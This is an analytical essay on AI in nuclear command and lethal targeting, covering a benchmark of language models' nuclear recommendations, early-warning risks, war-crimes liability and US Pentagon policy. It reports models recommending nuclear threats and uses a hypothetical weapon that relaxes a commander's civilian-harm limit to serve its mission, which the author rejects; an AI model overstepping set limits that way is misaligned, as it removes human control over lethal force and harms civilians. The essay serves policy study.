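In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used written scenarios instead of a game. They asked eight models to recommend one action from a short list in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

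In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so the difference from Payne's results is probably due largely to the setting, since a single question has no score, deadline or opponent who has just attacked.

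The answers also varied when a question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear strategies, but different answers to the same question about the same country are harder to defend.

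Neither study had human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis, but that experiment used older models.

### Petrov and the weight of a warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed American nuclear missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors as a real attack. The system had shown only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a report of an attack could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate at once.

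A program that launched whenever the system reported missiles would have started a nuclear war that night. A rule to ignore small attacks would have prevented the launch, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, whereas Petrov worked it out on the spot.

The Soviet Union had not delegated its launch decision to the warning system, but the system could still have largely determined it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. Better software that gives a tenth as many false alarms raises this to about 9%, so the alarm is still probably false. But a leader who has minutes to respond and hears only that the system is right on 99.99% of days might easily believe the alarm.

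A second, independent sensor helps much more. If each sensor gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, both will do so on the same day only once every million days, and the chance that a joint alarm is real rises to about 91%. This advantage could disappear if AI merged the two feeds into a single assessment and the officer on duty could no longer see that one sensor had detected nothing. The officer would still formally decide what to report and the president whether to launch, but both would depend on how the software had weighed the evidence.

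Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. That could make a false alarm easier to recognise, for example if software flagged a disagreement between two sensors. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry instead that AI will overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation. Which of these happens depends largely on what information the system displays and how much time decision-makers have to read it.

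It is unclear how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes this integration as under way and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though it continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Both could be right, since even a low-priority programme can advance faster than safeguards for it are developed.

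### What nuclear states have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India made its statement in February 2026, and Pakistan has endorsed the principle.

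The US-Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while a 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration repeated the US version in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. If early-warning software alone decided that missiles were incoming and a president then ordered a launch, this would arguably satisfy the US-Chinese statement but not the 2022 commitment.

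The Arms Control Association points out that states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. Some members of the US Congress have proposed a law that would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons.

Even people who favour using AI widely in nuclear command tend to oppose automating the decision to launch. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI was appropriate for nearly the whole system except automated weapons release "with humans not on the loop". Taken literally, that wording would still allow a machine to launch unless a person vetoed it, though the speaker may not have meant that. The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters greatly in a nuclear crisis, because a leader who is dead, asleep or cut off cannot veto a launch.

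### Perimeter and the case for delegation

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't communicate with the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still decided whether to launch. Some form of the system may still be active.

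This design supports the best argument for some delegation. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Perimeter could therefore make a panicked launch less likely as well as deter an attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as fundamentally defensive and notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American equivalent.

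The argument is weaker for a country whose missile submarines can already retaliate after a first strike. It also depends on the sensors and the communications check. An accidental explosion combined with a broken link could look like a successful attack, leaving the officer in the bunker to decide whether to launch. A machine cannot panic, but it also cannot feel fear, and Payne suggests that human fear may partly explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused for so long. Fear clearly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

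Delegation might also make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer can be programmed to carry it out anyway. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage.

*Delegating Destruction* tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

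- Among 800 members of the public in 2023, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%.
- A second sample of about 1,060 people in 2024 read a milder description that did not stress who had the final say. They still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it.
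- In a sample of 117 members of Parliament, the automated threat lowered support for defying Russia by about nine percentage points, although the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% either way.

Each MP read both versions, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Participants given the automated version also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might never know. Most importantly, the experiments tested a threat by an invader, so they suggest that automation could help a country get away with aggression, not that it would prevent war.

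Even for the country making the threat, the gain may not be worth the risk. Suppose the nine-point effect on MPs means that NATO is nine points more likely to back down, and that a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad for Russia as winning the dispute would be good. Then an added risk of about 1 in 11,000 of accidental nuclear war would cancel out the benefit. At the false-launch rate in the crisis example, the system would exceed that risk in a single day. If NATO automated its response too, neither side would be able to back down.

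## What happens to command responsibility

After an unlawful strike, investigators look for the people who ordered it, launched it or failed to prevent it. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, notes that in traditional operations they can usually trace an action to a person or group. When an AI system makes the launch decision, there may be no one who intended that attack. Prosecutors must then look for fault in what people did earlier, and they may find only carelessness when a war crime requires intent.

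### Liability for launching or ordering an attack

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes people liable for war crimes they commit alone, jointly or through another person, and for those they order or induce. It also covers people who help, for example by providing the means, but only if their purpose is to facilitate the crime.

A conviction at the ICC usually requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as the death of civilians, a person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's appeal judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. So a pilot who knowingly bombs a working school commits a war crime, as does the officer who ordered it. At least at the ICC, it is not a war crime if the pilot honestly mistook the school for a barracks, even if the mistake was careless.

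The United States, Russia, China and Israel don't belong to the International Criminal Court, so their own courts would handle most cases against their forces, under their own definitions of command responsibility.

### Liability for failing to stop subordinates

Command responsibility covers superiors who neither launched nor ordered the attack. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors of a military commander must prove that:

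- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

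Effective control means the material ability to prevent crimes, repress them or refer them for prosecution. The trial judges in the case of the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba listed signs of such control, including the power to give orders, move units, discipline members and start investigations. Appeal judges overturned Bemba's conviction in 2018 on other grounds.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based the doctrine of command responsibility on the superior's power to control subordinates. According to rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network, a commander who could have prevented a crime but did not cannot make up for that failure by punishing the culprits afterwards. The tribunal, unlike the ICC, did not require proof that the commander's failure caused the crime.

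Courts also differ on what a commander has to know. *Article 86* of Protocol I (ICRC, 1977) covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability and held that awareness of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ICC's "should have known" standard is deliberately broader. The ICC's wording is the most promising for a prosecutor in a case involving machines.

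### Why a machine is not a subordinate

*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) argues that command responsibility cannot treat the machine as the offender. The doctrine requires a relationship between a human superior and a human subordinate, and a crime by the subordinate. A machine cannot commit that crime because it has no legal duties to breach and cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. A commander also cannot discipline it or send it to court.

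Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. As Spadaro summarises their argument, commanders can direct an autonomous weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it, much as they can with troops. Spadaro answers that commanders have this control over every weapon, and that it does not make a weapon such as a howitzer a subordinate.

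Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that command responsibility requires only that the machine carry out the forbidden act, such as attacking civilians, not that it intend to. They compare the machine to a soldier who escapes punishment because of a mental disorder, but whose commander can still be liable for not preventing the crime. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind. Spadaro's is the better reading of the present law, because if intent separates a war crime from a mistake, a court that ignored intent could convict commanders over accidents.

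Deactivating a machine stops it from repeating an error, which is one purpose of punishment. But deactivation does not deter other machines or give a victim's family anyone to hold accountable.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". The commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to have the system properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor the system and be able to halt it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the system. Scharf and Bazzy mainly discuss decision-support systems, but the idea would apply even more directly to systems that launch strikes themselves.

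The proposal would give commanders a strong reason to ask hard questions before using a system. However, defence lawyers would have a good argument against it under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor could reply that this rule covers crimes and not forms of liability. States could settle the matter by amending the treaty.

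The existing doctrine still applies to the people who command and use these systems. If a general learns that battery commanders are knowingly using drones to attack civilians, the general must stop them or face liability for their crimes.

### The commander who activated the system

Suppose a battery commander switches a system to automatic fire for the afternoon, with a supervisor who has 20 seconds to veto each strike. The system finds a launcher truck beside a school. The truck drives off behind trees, but the system wrongly places it inside the school's covered yard and fires. The supervisor doesn't veto the strike, which kills 30 children and misses the launcher.

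The battery commander's liability depends mostly on what the commander knew when switching the system on. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, while negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

| What the commander knew | Mental state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The system would hit the school | Intent or knowledge | A war crime, including at the ICC |
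| In tests, the system had often mistaken schools for military sites | Recklessness | Probably no crime at the ICC, but possibly a war crime elsewhere or manslaughter under national law |
| Nothing about those tests, because the commander hadn't read the report | Negligence | Discipline, or a national offence such as dereliction of duty |
| The system had passed realistic tests, and the limits were sensible | No fault | No personal liability |

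Courts disagree most about recklessness. In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's general standard seems to exclude it. If the missile had hit the real launcher and killed children next door, prosecutors would also have to prove under the Rome Statute that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

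Repeated strikes make it harder to distinguish taking a risk from knowing the result. If a system hits the wrong object in 2% of strikes, a commander who activates it for one strike takes a small risk. Over 200 independent strikes, the chance that it hits the wrong object at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A commander who activates it for all 200 can be nearly certain that it will hit a wrong object, without knowing which one or when.

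It is unclear whether a court would count this as knowledge. Anyone running a long bombing campaign knows that some bombs will go astray, and prosecutors don't treat that alone as a crime. But people can still reconsider each attack there. If no human is involved in real time, activating the system may be the last human decision about all 200 attacks.

### The supervisor with a veto

If the supervisor recognised the school and deliberately let the strike proceed, a prosecutor could argue that the supervisor committed the crime by staying silent. The duty under Protocol I to cancel such an attack supports that argument, but the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission, so a conviction at the ICC would be uncertain.

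Proof would also be difficult, because silence doesn't show investigators whether the supervisor agreed, hesitated or never saw the alert.

A supervisor who failed to stop a wrongful strike while reading a magazine was negligent and could face discipline, but one who had five alerts at once and four seconds to respond to the relevant one may have done nothing wrong. Spadaro notes that blame presupposes the ability to avoid the wrongful act. An operator who could not intervene therefore cannot be blamed, and sometimes neither can one who could not understand how the system reached its output.

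### The officer who approved the system

The senior officer who approved the system for service did so months earlier and knew nothing of this school. Malik and colleagues, writing about cyber weapons, describe this delay as a gap that lets a commander deny knowing what the system later did. Under the Blaškić standard, knowing what a system could do does not count as having information that crimes are about to happen.

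The ICC's broader standard applies only if a subordinate of the senior officer committed a crime, and a battery commander who was merely careless may not have committed one. Liability for assisting a crime requires the purpose of facilitating it, which an officer who wanted an effective weapon did not have.

But an officer who keeps the system in service after reports of similar errors arrive knowingly accepts the risk. This could support a charge in a court that accepts recklessness, and at the very least would be a strong reason for dismissal. Armed forces should therefore record who received each error report and when.

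### The company that built it

Scharf and Bazzy would treat some developers and procurement officers as commanders, because their choices about data and thresholds shape the attacks. They are right that a programmer can influence a strike more than the officer at the console. But command responsibility requires effective control, which means being able to prevent or punish crimes by forces, and a programmer who left the project two years ago can do neither. A company that can disable its software remotely has more power than a traditional arms maker, though it still controls only a weapon and not the forces using it.

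A developer who built the system to kill civilians could be guilty of aiding a war crime, and one who hid bad test results might be guilty of fraud. Ordinary design mistakes usually lead to civil claims. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) distinguishes civil liability, which usually ends in compensation, from criminal liability, which can end in prison. It treats the difference as important for both commanders and designers.

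Civil claims face obstacles too. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a US appeals court threw out a lawsuit that families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and the makers of the Aegis combat system. The court found that the rule protecting the government from claims over combat also barred the claims against the companies. A family from the school would probably meet the same defence in an American court.

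### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone goes to prison. Malik and colleagues base this on Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own. So if an army fields an AI system, the state is responsible whether a soldier or the program chose the target. The test of "effective control" over an operation, which is much harder to meet, applies when a state acts through outside groups. The Rome Statute confirms that its rules on individual guilt do not affect state responsibility.

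The state can therefore owe compensation for the school even if no one involved was culpable enough to be convicted. But it owes nothing unless the strike broke a rule, and the strike may not have done so if the army took every feasible precaution and the error was unforeseeable. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons.

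Families also need a court that can hear the claim or a government willing to pay. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such payments help families but may do little to change how the next commander sets a launch threshold.

A state could also investigate itself fully without telling its public anything. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined committees in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

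### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns from experience, its maker and operator may not have enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of their actions.

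In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that this is difficult when an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. Blaming the programmer may be unfair if the programmer warned that the machine could choose wrongly. The commander didn't make the choice, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. The machine can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can justly be held responsible, using the weapon is unethical.

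The usual reply is that the commander who activates the weapon remains responsible. A commander can know that errors happen without being able to predict a particular one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar point from civil law, where the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it happens need not be. On this view, unpredictability is a known risk, and a commander who ignores it is at fault.

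This answers Matthias and Sparrow when a commander activates the system carelessly, but not when the commander read the test results, set tight limits and had bad luck. The case for blaming the careful commander is weak, just as it is when a well-maintained guided bomb fails to steer. War has always included wrongful deaths for which nobody deserves prison. If Sparrow's premise would also rule out guided bombs, it is too strict.

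*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choices, not from the technology. Armed forces can decide in advance who must approve, monitor and explain each system. Australia's defence policy, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI and a written record of each delegation. An institution can give that officer a duty to explain and repair what goes wrong, but the officer's guilt still depends on what they knew and could do.

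According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US position is that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. That covers everyone important, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them. After the school strike, the operator could point to the commander, the commander could point to the test report, and the tester could point to an update that arrived after the test.

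Mistaken strikes launched by humans also rarely lead to prison. After the 2015 strike on an Afghan hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. Delegation mainly matters where a person would have acted with intent. A soldier who shoots civilians in revenge commits a crime, but if a machine kills the same civilians because of a fault, the only people left to prosecute may be those who were careless. Convictions could therefore become rarer even if wrongful deaths did not.

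### Meaningful human command

Some researchers want people to command machines as they command junior officers, instead of controlling each action. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. A commander would specify beforehand what a machine may do in a range of situations. This would create a legal link between the commander and a machine that later loses contact.

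*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them work out how. The machine receives the commander's intent as goals and constraints and acts on its own within them. The paper argues that there is no accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to deployment.

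In one example, which involves a casualty evacuation rather than a strike, a commander tells a robot vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle can't get a message through, so it takes the detour anyway because that serves the larger aim of saving the soldier. The commander later approves the detour, and the soldier reaches hospital.

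Letting a system relax a limit to serve the larger aim is sensible for an ambulance but would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the commander has ordered the system to ask before any strike that might kill more than five civilians. The system estimates seven deaths, the link is down, and the enemy launcher it is targeting is about to fire on a city. If the system may relax the limit, it will strike without asking, and the commander's later disapproval will not undo the strike. An order to a weapon needs limits that the system cannot reinterpret, even when keeping them means failing the mission.

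Blycha and colleagues come closer to this with a proposal to turn the rules of engagement and the commander's intent into instructions that a separate mechanism enforces. The mechanism would block any engagement outside those instructions or refer it to a named commander. The machine's authority would lapse outside a fixed area and period, even without a radio link. This could work for boundaries and target types, but not for proportionality.

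The comparison with junior officers has another weakness. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. A lieutenant who exceeds an order shares responsibility and may face a court martial, but a commander who gives a machine the same freedom has nobody to share the blame with. Hepworth and colleagues propose holding the whole military unit accountable, which might help armed forces learn from errors, but the ICC can only try individual people.

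### The standard for a commander with 90 seconds

An Australian Army article in The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve an ally's AI recommendation. The article is mainly about the standard the commander has to meet, and its author finds none in published Australian doctrine. The commander answers to Australian law for a recommendation from a system that Australians did not build or review and can't fully audit. Under the ordinary legal test, a court would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

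That test could become too easy to pass. If every commander has 90 seconds and sees a confidence score of 0.94, accepting the score may start to look reasonable because everyone does it. A better standard would also cover the commander's conduct before the alert, including whether the commander knew how often the system had been wrong in similar terrain and whether they objected to a process that allowed only 90 seconds.

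The article offers draft procedures for units to develop. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. Another requires a review after the strike that records the same details and how people verified the target. These procedures would give investigators much better evidence, but they would not prove that the commander thought about each item, since people can go through a checklist without paying attention.

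The author ends by reminding commanders, "You can say no." That option exists only while a person approves the strike.

### Orders become settings

Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order cannot use it as a defence if they knew it was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful. An officer who wants to bomb a school normally needs at least one other person to agree to help, and that person risks prison.

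A machine receives settings instead of orders. Under the simple launch rule, setting the threshold at 0.5 means counting a wrongful strike as no worse than a missed opportunity. A gunner would probably object to an order to fire whenever the odds are slightly better than even, but a technician who types "0.50" into a configuration screen may see nothing to object to, because the number doesn't look like an unlawful order.

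Some language models refuse violent requests, but a supplier can train them not to, and their refusals may not be based on the law. Armed forces could preserve more of the human check by describing each setting in plain language and having a second officer and a lawyer sign the description. For the 0.5 threshold, it might read, "At this setting, we accept one strike on a wrong vehicle for each strike on a real launcher." An officer who signed that would find it hard to claim later that they did not understand the setting.

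### Records instead of testimony

When a human decides to launch a strike, investigators can ask the people involved what they saw and why they fired. If a machine made the decision, much of the evidence is in sensor data, settings and software logs. Scharf and Bazzy regard such "black box" data as an objective account of what happened inside the system. Logs can be more reliable than memory, as they were in the Vincennes case.

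But a log may record that the software scored the school 0.93 as a launcher site, but not why. Someone who understands the model has to interpret the log, and that person may work for the company that built the model. The armed force under investigation may also control the only copy. Logs will be useful in court only if investigators can obtain and rerun the exact version of the software.

### Blame for a strike that nobody could stop

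Logs may make the supervisor look guiltier than anyone else. The record of the school strike would show that the supervisor had 20 seconds to veto it and did not. It would contain much less about the officer who cut the crew from twelve to two, or the designer who put the building's label on a second screen.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Something similar can happen even when the supervisor was at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

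The Lieber Institute article warns that human judgment can become nominal when operators face a large number of targets. Courts and inquiries should therefore test whether the supervisor could realistically have used the veto. They could show the same screens and alerts to 20 trained officers who don't know the outcome, and give each of them the same 20 seconds the supervisor had. If 18 stop the strike, the supervisor probably should have stopped it too. If only two do, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or approved the arrangement, and investigators should question those people first.

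## Rules set by governments, armed forces and AI suppliers

In the United States, the rules for people who design a launch system with a 20-second veto come mainly from a Pentagon directive, the yearly defence act and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, members of Congress tried to write parts of it into law, and the Pentagon broke with an AI supplier that wanted a stricter rule.

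### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Directive, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

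Suppose a commander orders a drone on Monday to attack any launcher of a certain model in a valley on Thursday. The commander has chosen the target type, the area and the hours. If the commander also understood how the drone works and judged the mission lawful, that could plausibly count as an appropriate level of judgment. Nobody approves the individual attack on Thursday, and the Directive doesn't require anyone to.

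Its rules for the weapon are more specific. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

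These tests could catch a drone that strays over the ridge or keeps searching for targets after 6 p.m. They would probably not catch one that dives at a real launcher beside a school, because that drone is attacking a permitted type of target within the permitted area and hours.

Senior officials must also approve the weapon twice. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Each approval covers a type of weapon, so it can apply to thousands of drones and every launch they later make.

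The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that nobody has to update Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected. If a waiver were issued on the first day of a 38-day campaign like the one against Iran, a notice sent on time might not reach Congress until eight days before the end.

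### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive exempts cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions steered by hand, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Some of these exemptions are harmless, such as the one for unguided munitions, which make no decisions. The exemption for mines is odder because some mines, such as the CAPTOR, make their own launch decisions.

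Software in a command post is the most important uncertain case. Suppose an AI agent picks targets and sends firing orders to ordinary guided missiles. The Pentagon could treat the agent as planning software, which is not a weapon, and the missiles as weapons that hit only the targets they are given. But the Directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have selected the target, and an operator is a person. A lawyer could therefore argue that the agent and the missiles together are an autonomous weapon. A Just Security article argues that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, and this case would be a good place to start.

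The 2026 defence act also partly covers such software. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. A launch system operated by 40 officers would fall below that threshold even if it controlled many missiles, and it is unclear how far the new standards would apply to it.

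### "Always in the loop"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop whenever the armed forces use autonomous systems, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the Directive, one "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using fully autonomous weapons, which it describes as "out of the loop".

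The official may have meant that a human has been in the loop in practice so far. Outsiders can't check this, because senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons. That claim also seems inconsistent with the automatic modes of older systems such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot battery.

The official may instead have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on. That is almost certainly true, but a person also decides to lay a landmine, which then explodes without anyone choosing the victim. The official also limited the promise to "critical operational decisions", which lets the Pentagon choose which decisions it covers.

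A reporter or senator would do better to ask whether a given weapon will launch if nobody does anything. If it will, people have at most a veto. The answer could also change from one day to the next, because the Directive lets the Pentagon switch many weapons from needing human approval to being subject only to a human veto.

### The new targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 may encourage delegating strike decisions to AI. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the doctrine envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. If that applied to strikes, AI would launch them unless a person vetoed them. But an "action" could be anything from turning a camera to firing a missile, and the Pentagon has not released the text.

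The missing text matters because the 2018 edition rules out authorising a risk to civilians by a purely mechanistic or numeric process. If the new edition keeps that sentence, a commander could hardly let software decide whether destroying a launcher justifies the risk to children nearby. The Directive contains nothing equally clear to replace the sentence if it is dropped.

Because the Pentagon keeps the doctrine secret, foreign readers have to guess what it contains. Life.ru, a news site that the Russian government helps to fund, relayed the Bloomberg story as *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* ("The Pentagon will trust AI to choose strike targets in future wars", 2026). The article's summary mentions only a more important role for AI, but a Russian officer who wants to delegate launch decisions can quote the headline. This secrecy has probably slightly increased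 the fear that an opponent will delegate first.

### The order to revise the Directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year.

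Basumallik and colleagues quote the memorandum's aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording doesn't settle who makes the launch decision, because a system that a general has authorised to fire by itself still respects the chain of command.

Senator Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. A week after the order, he asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, and how the new version would guard against friendly fire and enemy manipulation. He wanted answers by 26 June and had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him.

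Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders do have good reason to reject a drone that attacks their own trucks, but they have less reason to reject one that reliably hits launchers, even those next to schools. Horowitz still thinks Congress should pass a law setting out the human role in decisions about force.

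No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version from the public. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know of an unpublished revision. The 2023 edition is the latest one outsiders can hold the Pentagon to.

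When a new edition of the Pentagon's policy appears, the parts to compare are the senior review, the waiver and the duty to break off an attack that exceeds its limits. The phrase about human judgment is so flexible that the Pentagon could leave it unchanged while loosening all the other requirements.

### The Senate committee's text

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules for autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence act. The Arms Control Association says the draft largely endorses such weapons, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules came mostly from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

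The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene in an attack or end it;
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
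- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

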